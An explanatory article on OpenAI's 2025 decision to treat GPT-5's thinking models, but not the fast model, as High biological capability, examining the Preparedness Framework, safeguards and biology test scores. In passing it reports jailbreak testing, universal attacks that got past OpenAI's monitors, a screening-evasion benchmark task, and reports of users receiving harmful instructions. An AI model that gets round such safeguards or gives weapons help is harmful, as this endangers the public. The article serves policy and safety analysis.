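# OpenAI's High biological capability designation for GPT-5's thinking models but not its fast models

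## How OpenAI decided which models were dangerous, up to July 2025

GPT-5 is a family of AI language models that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, released on August 7, 2025. ChatGPT users saw a single product, but a component called the router sent each message to one of several models: a fast one that answered most questions, a slower "thinking" one for harder problems, or smaller versions of both. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the models, OpenAI said it would treat the thinking model as "High capability" in biology and chemistry. Roughly, that means the model is good enough to help a person with some technical training make a known biological or chemical weapon, and so requires special safeguards. OpenAI did not list the fast model, ChatGPT's default, among the models those safeguards covered.

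Whether that split makes sense depends on what "High" means and who decides it. OpenAI set out both in a policy whose second version was then almost four months old.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the policy under which the company tests its models for capabilities that could cause severe harm and works out what protections they need. "Severe harm" is a high bar: OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Version 2 carries the date April 15, 2025, and it governed everything OpenAI decided about GPT-5 that August. (A year later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a rewrite was under way.)

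OpenAI tracks three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can provide "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors that enables them to "create known biological or chemical threats".

OpenAI spells out two of those terms. A novice is "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", so the person in question is closer to a biology undergraduate than to a random member of the public. Assistance is counterfactual when it goes beyond what that person could have managed with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. That date falls before ChatGPT existed, which has a consequence: a new model can't stay under the threshold merely because last year's chatbots already offered the same help. (OpenAI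 does reserve the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable ones. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, and it promises to stay more protective than the other developer.)

OpenAI doesn't define "meaningful" or say how many novices must succeed. One reader could consider the threshold crossed when a model enables one novice in a thousand to succeed, while another could wait until it enables most of them. Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean giving amateurs a model and seeing who produces a pathogen. OpenAI instead tests proxies, such as knowledge of sensitive protocols and skill at working out why a lab procedure failed. It prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for the whole biological and chemical category, because biological threats can be worse than chemical ones.

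The Critical threshold is much higher. A model reaches it if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a novel agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's Class A (high mortality, easy transmission), or if it can use connected tools and equipment to complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post that introduced version 2 of the framework, distinguishes High capability, which could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could introduce unprecedented ones.

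A High model needs security controls against theft, and adequate safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. A Critical model needs safeguards while it is still in development, and the policy is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would suffice. Only High matters for the events of 2025, because OpenAI did not use Critical until September 2026, when a model called Astra met it in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

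### From test scores to a decision

The procedure begins with automated tests, which OpenAI calls Scalable Evaluations. For each test, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. To find the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use its most capable settings, the best available supporting software, and a "helpful-only" version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

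The results go into a Capabilities Report, which goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can also ask for a "deep dive", which might involve laboratory studies, outside evaluators or probing by human experts.

Scores inform this determination, but OpenAI says it "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including evidence about how sound the tests were. The framework gives no numerical values for its indicative thresholds, so outsiders can compare a published score with, for example, an expert's, but can't check whether it meets a threshold. The SAG might discount a worrying score because it distrusts the test. It might also recommend treating a model as High without proof that the model meets the threshold, as happened in July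 2025.

For a High model, OpenAI writes a second document, the Safeguards Report. It describes how severe harm could occur, the protections against each route to harm, the evidence that those protections work, and the remaining risk. The SAG then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes changes. It requires the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and again OpenAI sets no numerical threshold.

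The SAG advises, but OpenAI's leadership, meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members and can act without their participation; under the framework, the SAG cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The management of a company that wants to sell the model therefore decides whether to designate it High, based on expert advice. The main outside check is public disclosure. OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasoning for major releases, along with information about the safeguards on any High model, and it does so mostly in system cards.

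OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to every frontier model the company plans to release, significant new agents, and major changes to how an existing model is deployed. It uses the terms "model", "system" and "deployment" without making clear which of them carries the designation.

### Fast models and thinking models

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users chose a model by name from a menu. The options included GPT-4o and o3, which OpenAI describes as the predecessors of GPT-5's fast and thinking models respectively. GPT-4o starts answering immediately, while o3 first writes a long internal chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and the smaller o4-mini attributes this behavior to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards the model when its reasoning leads to a good result. Language models write their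 output one small piece of text at a time, so a long chain of thought takes more time and computation, which is a good reason to keep a fast model for everyday questions.

Thinking for longer doesn't supply facts that a model never learned. On SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, o3 got 54% right without web access and GPT-4o got 44%, according to figures OpenAI published with GPT-5. That gap is real but modest. Reasoning probably matters more on problems with several steps, such as troubleshooting an experiment.

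Reasoning also helps a model refuse harmful requests, because it can reason about the safety rules before it answers. OpenAI took requests for help with non-violent crime and put them inside a known jailbreak, a prompt used to get around a model's refusals. o3 responded safely 98.5% of the time and GPT-4o 93.7%. So a fast model may well be less capable of giving dangerous help but easier to jailbreak, and anyone deciding on safeguards has to consider both.

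### The first High designation

o3 and o4-mini were the first models to go through version 2 of the framework. The SAG found that neither reached High in any category.

Two months later, in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 18, 2025), OpenAI predicted that upcoming models would reach High in biology. It acknowledged that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about how people make biological weapons. It also disclosed that early versions of its safeguards were already running on o3 and many other current models, all below the High threshold, and that it had deployed monitors for suspicious biological activity on every product surface with frontier models. The framework requires safeguards for High models but doesn't prevent OpenAI from using them on models it hasn't designated High.

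On July 17, 2025, ChatGPT agent became the first product that OpenAI classed as High for biological risk, Fortune (2025) reported. The agent was a new model from o3's family that could browse the web, run code in a terminal and read a user's connected files. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the designation precautionary. It argued that earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and that although each recent gain looked minor alone, enough of them would bring a model to that level.

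The test results fit that description fairly well:

| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 108 open-ended questions on faulty lab protocols | Best of the models tested | Below the median of 19 PhD scientists (42%) |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | No better than earlier models | Every model, GPT-4o included, beat the average human score (40%) |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit lab knowledge | Above the 80th-percentile PhD expert (63%) | Below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
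| Ten very hard questions that need a literature search | 4 correct | o3 averaged 1.5 |

The last row comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that tested the agent for OpenAI. It picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the sample is small and biased against o3. Still, the result matches SecureBio's other findings. The agent performed at about o3's level except on tasks that rewarded finding and combining many sources, where it had some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

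Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the model. They thought it had substantial potential to help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They also thought that an undergraduate would still need practical skills and judgment, and that the model's errors could set even a semi-experienced person back by months and cost thousands of dollars. The strongest of these findings concerns people with laboratory experience, while the High threshold concerns novices. On this evidence, it was reasonable for OpenAI to apply the designation as a precaution and to be reluctant to say that the model had met the threshold.

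The designation brought several safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and never to give detailed, actionable assistance on dual-use biology, which could serve either medicine or an attack. Automated monitors checked all of the agent's traffic and could block an answer before the user saw it. If a user sought help with a biological threat, OpenAI could ban the account after automated and human review and, in extreme cases, report the user to the police. OpenAI also opened a bug bounty for researchers who could find a universal jailbreak (a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many questions). It described security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy.

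When people with biosafety-related PhDs tried to extract forbidden material, the trained model responded safely to 87.9% of their challenging prompts, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, which had no High designation. Training therefore left roughly one prompt in eight for the other layers to catch. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with privileged access to the monitors' reasoning, found seven universal attacks that got past those layers in early versions of the product. OpenAI patched all seven before describing them.

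OpenAI also tested whether people without a biology background benefited from the version of ChatGPT agent that users would get. Participants took quizzes on producing anthrax and the toxin abrin, once with ordinary search tools and once with ChatGPT agent. With ChatGPT agent, the average score rose from 44.7% to 50.5% on abrin and fell from 37.8% to 36.9% on anthrax. The study could reliably detect only a large effect and found none, so a small effect remains possible.

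OpenAI applied the designation to "this launch". The launch consisted of one model inside one product, so the designation covered everything a user of the agent could reach.

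## What OpenAI decided for each GPT-5 model in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks after ChatGPT agent, and the launch included several models. The system card calls the fast models gpt-5-main and gpt-5-main-mini, a smaller version. The thinking models are gpt-5-thinking and two smaller versions, gpt-5-thinking-mini and gpt-5-thinking-nano. A sixth name, gpt-5-thinking-pro, refers to gpt-5-thinking with parallel test-time compute, a setting that uses more computation on a question by working on it along several lines at once.

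In ChatGPT, "GPT-5" meant the whole system, including the router, but *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) explains that "gpt-5" meant only the thinking model in the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. Developers could also buy access to ChatGPT's fast model through the API, under the name gpt-5-chat-latest and at the same price as gpt-5. The system card omits this and lists only thinking models as available through the API.

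| Model | Predecessor | Where OpenAI offered it | Designation in the system card | Named under the biology safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | GPT-4o | ChatGPT; API as gpt-5-chat-latest | None | No |
| gpt-5-main-mini | GPT-4o-mini | ChatGPT, after a user reaches the usage limit | None | No |
| gpt-5-thinking | o3 | ChatGPT; API as gpt-5 | High | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | ChatGPT, after a user reaches the usage limit; API as gpt-5-mini | None of its own | Yes |
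| gpt-5-thinking-nano | GPT-4.1-nano | API as gpt-5-nano | None | No |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | o3 Pro | ChatGPT, for Pro subscribers | High, as a setting of gpt-5-thinking | Yes |

The fast model, which people used most, was among the models with no designation. OpenAI made GPT‑5 the default for every signed-in user, with the fast model answering most questions, according to its main launch announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). Paying users could also select the thinking model by name. OpenAI warned that full reasoning might take a few days to reach free users, so for some of them GPT‑5 may at first have been mostly the fast model. VentureBeat put ChatGPT's audience at 700 million people a week.

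### One model or the whole launch

OpenAI worded the designation in more than one way. In the system card's introduction, it treated gpt-5-thinking as High capability in biology and chemistry, and in the launch announcement it did the same for "GPT‑5 thinking". But in the card's section on biological tests, OpenAI wrote that it had decided to treat "this launch" as High. Taken literally, that would include gpt-5-main and everything else released that day.

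OpenAI almost certainly didn't mean that. In the same passage, OpenAI goes on to discuss what "this model" could do for a novice, and justifies the decision by citing future updates to gpt-5-thinking. Further on, OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group recommended High for "the release of gpt-5-thinking".

The phrase also looks like boilerplate. OpenAI used nearly the same sentence about ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and again in May 2026 in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). Each of those cards covered a single new model, so "launch" and "model" referred to the same thing. The choice between the two words mattered for GPT-5 because that launch included several models, but OpenAI reused the July wording.

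The High designation presumably applies to a model at every speed. For gpt-5-thinking-pro, OpenAI says it treats gpt-5-thinking as High whether or not parallel compute is on. It didn't address the opposite case, in which the model thinks less. Developers can set gpt-5 to "minimal" reasoning effort, which makes it answer quickly with little chain of thought. OpenAI points out that this is still a different model from ChatGPT's fast one. The biology safeguards cover all gpt-5-thinking traffic, so they apply to a quick answer from gpt-5 at minimal effort, but a quick answer from gpt-5-chat-latest comes from a model that OpenAI doesn't name as covered.

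(A caution about the text: OpenAI has revised the web version of the system card since August 2025. It marks one section, on monitoring chains of thought, as an addition from April 24, 2026. The designation itself doesn't depend on any later edit, because the announcement of August 7 contains it too. The list of models that the safeguards cover is less secure, since it comes from the web version of the card.)

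### Mini and nano

gpt-5-thinking-mini has the safeguards without the label. OpenAI names it beside gpt-5-thinking at each step: the training to refuse weapons requests, the monitors that read its traffic, the bans for users who seek a biological threat, and the extra checks on developers. OpenAI was also planning a program to give vetted life scientists a less restricted version of both models, which would make little sense if ordinary gpt-5-thinking-mini were unrestricted. Yet no sentence in the card designates it as High.

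OpenAI may have considered mini part of gpt-5-thinking for this purpose and seen no need to designate it separately, or it may have thought mini fell short of High and protected it anyway, as it had already done with o3. Either way, there was a strong practical reason to cover mini. Users who run out of thinking-model messages get mini instead, so without safeguards on mini, anyone could have avoided them by using up their allowance. Mini is also not far behind the full model in ability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, OpenAI reported 82.3% for mini and 85.7% for the full model.

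According to the system card, "a mini version of each model" takes over when a user reaches the usage limit. This suggests that a conversation with the fast model continues on gpt-5-main-mini and a conversation with the thinking model continues on gpt-5-thinking-mini. In the announcement, OpenAI told free users only that they would move to "GPT‑5 mini", which could refer to either mini model. Of the two, only gpt-5-thinking-mini is named in the safeguards.

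gpt-5-thinking-nano is the odd one out among the thinking models. OpenAI trained it to reason by the same kind of reinforcement learning as its larger siblings, but doesn't name it in the designation or anywhere in the description of the biology safeguards. In the card's appendix, nano appears among the smaller models that went through OpenAI's standard safety tests, which cover things like disallowed content and jailbreaks.

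OpenAI didn't publish its reasons for leaving nano out, though it may well have had good ones. The most likely explanation is that nano is too weak to be a concern. It answered 11% of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly, against 55% for gpt-5-thinking. But it scored 71.2% on GPQA Diamond, above the 66.3% of GPT-4.1, a much larger model that doesn't think before answering. Nano is also the cheapest model in the family, at a twenty-fifth of gpt-5's price for input.

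OpenAI's developer guide to safety checks in the API doesn't settle the matter. In it, OpenAI says it classifies "requests to GPT-5" by risk and can cut off an organization that repeatedly sends dangerous ones. "GPT-5" there could mean only the model that developers call gpt-5, or all the models with GPT-5 in their names. The narrow reading would leave out even mini, which OpenAI says it does cover, so the broad reading is somewhat more plausible. But the broad reading might also include gpt-5-chat-latest, so the guide is weak evidence either way.

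### The fast models

OpenAI appears never to have stated outright that gpt-5-main was below the High threshold in biology. In the cybersecurity section of the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says the whole "gpt-5 model series" is below the High threshold, but the biology section has no equivalent statement about the models outside the designation.

That OpenAI did not treat gpt-5-main as High is therefore an inference, but two pieces of evidence leave little doubt about it. A High designation requires safeguards, and OpenAI, which describes those safeguards at length, does not list gpt-5-main among the models they cover. Nine months later, in 2026, OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant the "first Instant model" that it was treating as High. Instant is the name OpenAI adopted after the August launch for the fast line that began with gpt-5-main.

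It's much less clear how OpenAI decided not to treat gpt-5-main as High. OpenAI reported a recommendation about gpt-5-thinking but nothing comparable about gpt-5-main, which the Preparedness Framework ought to have covered as ChatGPT's new default. The Safety Advisory Group may have examined gpt-5-main's results and found that they fell short of the threshold. Or it may have reasoned that if gpt-5-thinking was only near High, and gpt-5-main was less capable, then gpt-5-main didn't need to be treated as High. That argument would be sensible if someone had checked that gpt-5-main was less capable at the relevant tasks.

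The GPT-5 models without the High designation also have safeguards. OpenAI trained all the GPT-5 models in "safe completions", which teaches a model to keep its answer within safe limits, for example by staying general. Older training would have taught it either to comply or to refuse. OpenAI also describes its controls against the theft of model weights as protecting "the GPT-5 models", without separating fast from thinking. In June 2025, it said it was monitoring for suspicious biological activity wherever it offered frontier models. OpenAI attributes three safeguards specifically to gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini: training based on its classification of dangerous biology, two-stage monitoring of all traffic, and the account enforcement that goes with them.

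### Precaution and readiness

OpenAI gave two reasons for treating gpt-5-thinking as High, precaution and preparation for more capable models, neither of which depended on the model having crossed the threshold. In the card's introduction, OpenAI says it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but chose to act as if it might. It repeats this in the biology section, adding that the model "remains on the cusp" of High and that it is applying the designation "primarily" to prepare the organization for future updates to gpt-5-thinking, which may be more capable. In the announcement, OpenAI combines the two reasons, presenting the safeguards as a precaution that also prepares it for models that do have such capabilities.

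OpenAI's emphasis had shifted slightly since July, when it stressed that small gains add up. In August it mainly stressed rehearsal.

OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence that gpt-5-main could help a novice, but the same was true of GPT-4o and every chatbot before it. If a lack of proof were enough to justify the High designation, OpenAI would have to apply it to all of them. For gpt-5-thinking, unlike these models, OpenAI also claimed that the model was close to the threshold. Whether precaution should have extended to gpt-5-main depends on how close that model was and how close a model must be before OpenAI acts. OpenAI published neither judgment.

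Readiness is a better reason for the split, because OpenAI expected its thinking models to cross the High threshold first. Fortune (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, had told Axios in June 2025 that the company expected some successors of o3 to reach High. gpt-5-thinking is a successor of o3, but gpt-5-main isn't. If OpenAI wants monitors and enforcement working before a dangerous model arrives, it makes sense to practice on the line of models that will probably produce one.

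In both the system card and the announcement, OpenAI said it planned to combine the abilities of the fast and thinking models in a single model "in the near future". That model would have gpt-5-thinking's capabilities and gpt-5-main's traffic, so its safeguards would have to handle nearly everything people ask ChatGPT. Using the safeguards only on the thinking models would not fully prepare OpenAI for that. But extending them to gpt-5-main would affect more ordinary users, because OpenAI tuned its monitors to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible and accepted that they would sometimes block harmless ones. OpenAI didn't publicly discuss this trade-off for gpt-5-main.

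Both reasons concern what might be true or might soon become true, so the designation is a poor guide to how dangerous each model was in August 2025. The High designation did not mean that OpenAI had shown gpt-5-thinking to be dangerous. The lack of a label on gpt-5-main is even less informative because OpenAI stated no reason for it.

### "GPT-5" in the press

Most readers probably learned about the decision from the news, where the distinction between variants was easy to miss. Axios' *ChatGPT unlocks its next level with OpenAI's major GPT-5 update* (2025) reported that OpenAI was proceeding as if "GPT-5" ranked high for biological threat capability. "As if" fairly describes a precautionary decision, but "GPT-5" is too broad, since the designation covered only the thinking models. The Decoder, an AI news site, correctly named GPT-5-thinking but reported that it "is rated" high capability,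 which makes the decision sound like the result of a measurement.

The broad name is understandable. VentureBeat described thinking as a special mode that the router could engage, and on that description a warning about the thinking model is a warning about GPT-5. OpenAI encouraged this view by marketing GPT-5 as one unified system, and it also used the broad name in places where precision would have helped. Later in August it offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get answers to ten biological and chemical questions, starting from a clean chat. It defined the model in scope as "GPT‑5 only", so a researcher who jailbroke gpt-5-main could reasonably have wondered whether that counted.

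The shorthand became more of a problem in 2026, when the Wall Street Journal published an investigation into people who had asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons. According to The Decoder's summary, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI internally flagged "GPT-5" as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, then lowered the rating that fall. Both claims fit poorly with what OpenAI published. OpenAI said it made the designation as a precaution, without definitive evidence of such help, and the web version of the system card, which it edited in April 2026, still treats gpt-5-thinking as High.

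The Journal's sources may know about internal decisions that never reached the system card. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) notes that they included current and former employees of the major AI companies, including OpenAI, as well as policy advisers and bioweapons researchers. The lowered rating may also have been something other than the Preparedness designation, or it may have concerned only one variant. A system card records a decision at launch, so it can't rule out a later change that OpenAI didn't disclose.

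Some of the users in the investigation reportedly received step-by-step instructions that employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons, according to Pearl. The implications for the August decision depend on which model produced the answers. An answer from gpt-5-thinking would mean that the safeguards had failed, while one from gpt-5-main would have come from a model that OpenAI had not named as covered. Since the requests go back to the summer of 2025, some may have gone to GPT-4o or o3 before GPT-5 was released.

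## What the tests showed about the thinking and fast models

The test scores OpenAI published in August 2025 don't settle whether it had a good reason to treat gpt-5-thinking as High but not gpt-5-main. They show that gpt-5-thinking was about as good at biology as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in April, and OpenAI's discussion of the scores doesn't cover gpt-5-main. Results from related models suggest that gpt-5-main was probably weaker at this kind of work, but they don't show by how much.

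### Five biology tests

The GPT-5 system card covers five biology tests. Each consists of questions with graded answers, and nobody does any laboratory work.

| Test | Human comparison | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | None given | The helpful-only gpt-5-thinking seemed able to put together information on every stage |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | Median expert: 22.1% | All models scored higher |
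| ProtocolQA: 108 open-ended questions on faulty published protocols | Median of 19 PhD scientists: 42%; their consensus answers: 54% | All models scored lower than both; ChatGPT agent with browsing did best |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile PhD expert: 63%; consensus: 80% | All models scored above 63% and none above 80%; o3 did best |
| TroubleshootingBench: 52 lab protocols with three questions each | 80th-percentile score among 12 PhD experts: 36.4% | gpt-5-thinking did best, one percentage point ahead of o3 |

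By August, the long-form test could provide little new information. OpenAI had already described it as close to saturation in April, because helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini could also handle all five stages.

ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench both test whether a model can work out why an experiment failed, but they differ in how likely the model is to have seen the answer before. ProtocolQA uses published procedures with a glaring error added. For TroubleshootingBench, PhD scientists wrote procedures they had used themselves, changed several steps if a procedure came from a paper, and described failures caused by subtle or realistic mistakes. OpenAI calls the 36.4% expert score an "indicative threshold", a kind of number that the Preparedness Framework itself does not include.

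Automatically graded benchmarks like these question sets make up about half of OpenAI's biorisk evaluations, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Epoch AI considers these benchmarks valuable because they are the only type of evaluation that outsiders can easily compare over time and between companies.

As its framework requires, OpenAI tried to measure the most gpt-5-thinking could do. It let the model write longer answers than developers can request. It also tested gpt-5-thinking-pro, reasoning that extra computation can raise scores and that gpt-5-thinking was already near the threshold.

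gpt-5-main is absent from OpenAI's commentary on the biology tests, which names gpt-5-thinking, gpt-5-thinking-pro, o3 and ChatGPT agent. This is a little surprising, because OpenAI says the card focuses primarily on gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, and it compares gpt-5-main with GPT-4o on flattery, jailbreaks, factual errors and health advice. When OpenAI writes that "all models" beat some group of experts, it doesn't spell out which models it means, so the phrase is no evidence about the fast one.

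The outside testing that OpenAI describes also didn't cover the fast models. SecureBio compared gpt-5-thinking, o3, a helpful-only version of each, and xAI's Grok 4. US and UK government testers also examined gpt-5-thinking's biological capabilities, but OpenAI published no capability scores from their tests.

A test of gpt-5-main would have been informative because OpenAI thought gpt-5-thinking was on the cusp of the threshold. Skipping the weaker model would have been reasonable if the stronger one had fallen well short. OpenAI also had evidence that a model's place in the product line can be a poor guide to a particular dangerous skill. On simulated network attacks, a cybersecurity test in the same card, gpt-5-thinking-mini did noticeably better than the full gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI thinks this is probably because the smaller model typically worked at greater length. The result doesn't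 mean a fast model would beat a thinking one at biology.

### Level with o3

SecureBio ran its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical troubleshooting questions, ten times on each model. gpt-5-thinking averaged 41.4% and o3 averaged 42.0%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Human experts scored 22.6% on questions matched to each expert's field. o3 scored higher on questions about human pathogens (58.3% to 53.7%) and slightly higher on molecular biology (49.2% to 48.0%). gpt-5-thinking scored higher on the World Class Biology test (47.6% to 44.1%).

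SecureBio also gave the helpful-only versions longer tasks. As Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe it, the organization wanted to get beyond asking whether a model knows biology and find out whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. The results, on a scale from 0 to 1, again put the two models close together:

- On designing DNA fragments, o3 scored 1.00 and gpt-5-thinking 0.98.
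- On a harder version that adds the evasion of DNA-order screening, gpt-5-thinking led by 0.58 to 0.49.
- On programming a laboratory robot, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.15, while o3 and the human comparison group both scored 0.22.
- On designing plasmids (small loops of DNA) for virology, they scored 0.83 each.

Oddly, the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking scored lower than the ordinary version on some question sets. On human pathogens it scored 42.9%, about 11 points lower. The models rarely refused these questions, so removing refusals could raise scores only a little, and the extra training may have reduced the model's ability. The ordinary version's scores are probably the better measure of gpt-5-thinking's knowledge.

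OpenAI's own tests support the same conclusion. o3 was still the best model on tacit knowledge, and gpt-5-thinking led on TroubleshootingBench by only one point. In April, a helpful-only o3 with web access had beaten the median scientist on ProtocolQA, which no model did in the August results. The two results may not be comparable, because the August runs with browsing used a list of blocked websites and a check for cheating. Earlier in August, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) showed o3 scoring highest among the models it compared on both ProtocolQA and the virology questions.

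The designation is very hard to derive from the scores, because the Safety Advisory Group found in April that o3 did not reach High, then recommended High in August for gpt-5-thinking, which had roughly the same results. OpenAI's description of the risk hardly changed either. In April it wrote that several evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, and it used the same words about gpt-5-thinking. In July, OpenAI had argued for ChatGPT agent that small gains add up, but that argument hardly applies to gpt-5-thinking, which showed almost no gain over o3.

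The main change between April and August was in how OpenAI chose to treat a model close to the High threshold. The change is defensible and fits the company's explanation that it wanted to be ready for more capable models, but it also raises the standard for leaving a model out. If performance at about o3's level was now enough for a precautionary designation, the case for excluding gpt-5-main depends on that model having performed clearly below o3.

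### How far behind was gpt-5-main?

The card compares the fast and thinking models directly on two tests that have some bearing on biology:

| Test | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard (difficult health conversations) | 25.5% | 46.2% | 40.3% | 31.6% | 0.0% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions, no web access) | 46% | 55% | 22% | 54% | 44% |

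gpt-5-main trails gpt-5-thinking on both, as one would expect. Compared with the older models, though, it looks quite different from one test to the other. On HealthBench Hard it is much closer to o3 than to GPT-4o, while on SimpleQA it is barely ahead of GPT-4o. OpenAI also reports that gpt-5-main made fewer errors than every earlier model, o3 included, in three areas of health safety, such as failing to warn a user about a possible emergency. A new fast model can therefore beat an older thinking model at some things.

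Neither test provides much evidence about a model's biological weapons capability. HealthBench measures how well a model handles a conversation about someone's health. GPT-4o scored zero even though it knew some medicine, so the test must reward something besides knowledge. SimpleQA covers facts on many subjects and doesn't require the model to reason.

Which model looks more concerning also depends on the test. gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI covered with the biology safeguards, did far better than gpt-5-main on HealthBench Hard but less than half as well on SimpleQA, which tests factual recall. If remembered facts were what a would-be attacker mainly lacked, gpt-5-main needed the safeguards more than gpt-5-thinking-mini did.

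The Virology Capabilities Test is a better guide. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the organization built the test from questions that virologists, with almost six years of research experience on average, wrote from their own lab work. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include an image. The questions cover standard methods that researchers use every day, so a high score shows practical virology skill but doesn't show that a model would help with anything dangerous.

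Few, if any, public scores exist for gpt-5-main on this test, even though developers could buy access to the model. Scores are available for several related and competing models, most of them from the test's original paper, as listed on TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development* page, which tracks results on the test. The score for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from SecureBio.

| Model | Released | Thinks at length before answering? | Score |
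|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | No | 19% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | No | 34% |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 35% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | February 2025 | No | 28% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | Yes | 37% |
| o3 | April 2025 | Yes | 44% |

The results for OpenAI's models support separating fast models from thinking models. GPT-4o, the predecessor of gpt-5-main, scored below the human experts' 22%, while o3, the predecessor of gpt-5-thinking, scored about twice as high as the experts. GPT-4.5 scored lower than o1 despite being newer. On SimpleQA, a test of general facts, GPT-4o answered 44% of the questions correctly and o4-mini only 24%, yet o4-mini scored almost twice as high on virology. Broader factual knowledge clearly doesn't explain that advantage. Reasoning is the obvious candidate, although o4-mini was also almost a year newer.

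Results from the wider field led SecureBio to a different conclusion, that models can do well without long reasoning. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert, months before reasoning models arrived. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came within two points of o1 without long reasoning. SecureBio explains that each answer represents a consensus among a few virologists, while models have absorbed the advice of hundreds of specialists from papers, patents and online forums. If that is right, much of the skill comes from training, and a fast model can have it too.

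Whether GPT-4o outscores experts in virology depends on the test format. It scored above the human average of 40% on the older version of OpenAI's test, where each question had one correct choice. SecureBio's later version required test-takers to select every correct statement, and GPT-4o scored below the experts on it.

The older tacit-knowledge results are similarly mixed. GPT-4o scored 69% in its system card when OpenAI took the consensus of ten attempts, above the 63% that OpenAI later used for a strong PhD expert (though a consensus usually beats a single attempt). OpenAI found that its o1 models beat GPT-4o by a non-trivial margin. But in the April 2025 results, the only model below 63% was o3-mini, a small thinking model.

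gpt-5-main was newer than every model in the virology table, and it had improved greatly on GPT-4o in health. A fair guess is that it would have scored above the experts' 22% and below o3's 44%. That range is too wide to be reassuring. A score of 25% would have made the fast model look much like its predecessor, while a score of 38% would have put it level with o4-mini, whose successor OpenAI did cover with the biology safeguards.

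### What thinking adds

*Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of reasoning by varying how long GPT-5's thinking model could think. Comparing different models can't isolate this effect, because they also differ in size, age and training. On a selection of practical biology questions from LAB-Bench, the collection that includes ProtocolQA, the model's score rose from 66.6% at low reasoning effort to 74.4% at high effort. On GPQA's general science questions, it rose from 79.2% to 82.4%.

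Thinking for longer helped more with the practical biology than with the general science, though GPT-5 at low effort still kept about nine-tenths of its biology score. We can't infer from this comparison how gpt-5-main would have done, because low effort still involves some reasoning and gpt-5-main is a separate model with its own training.

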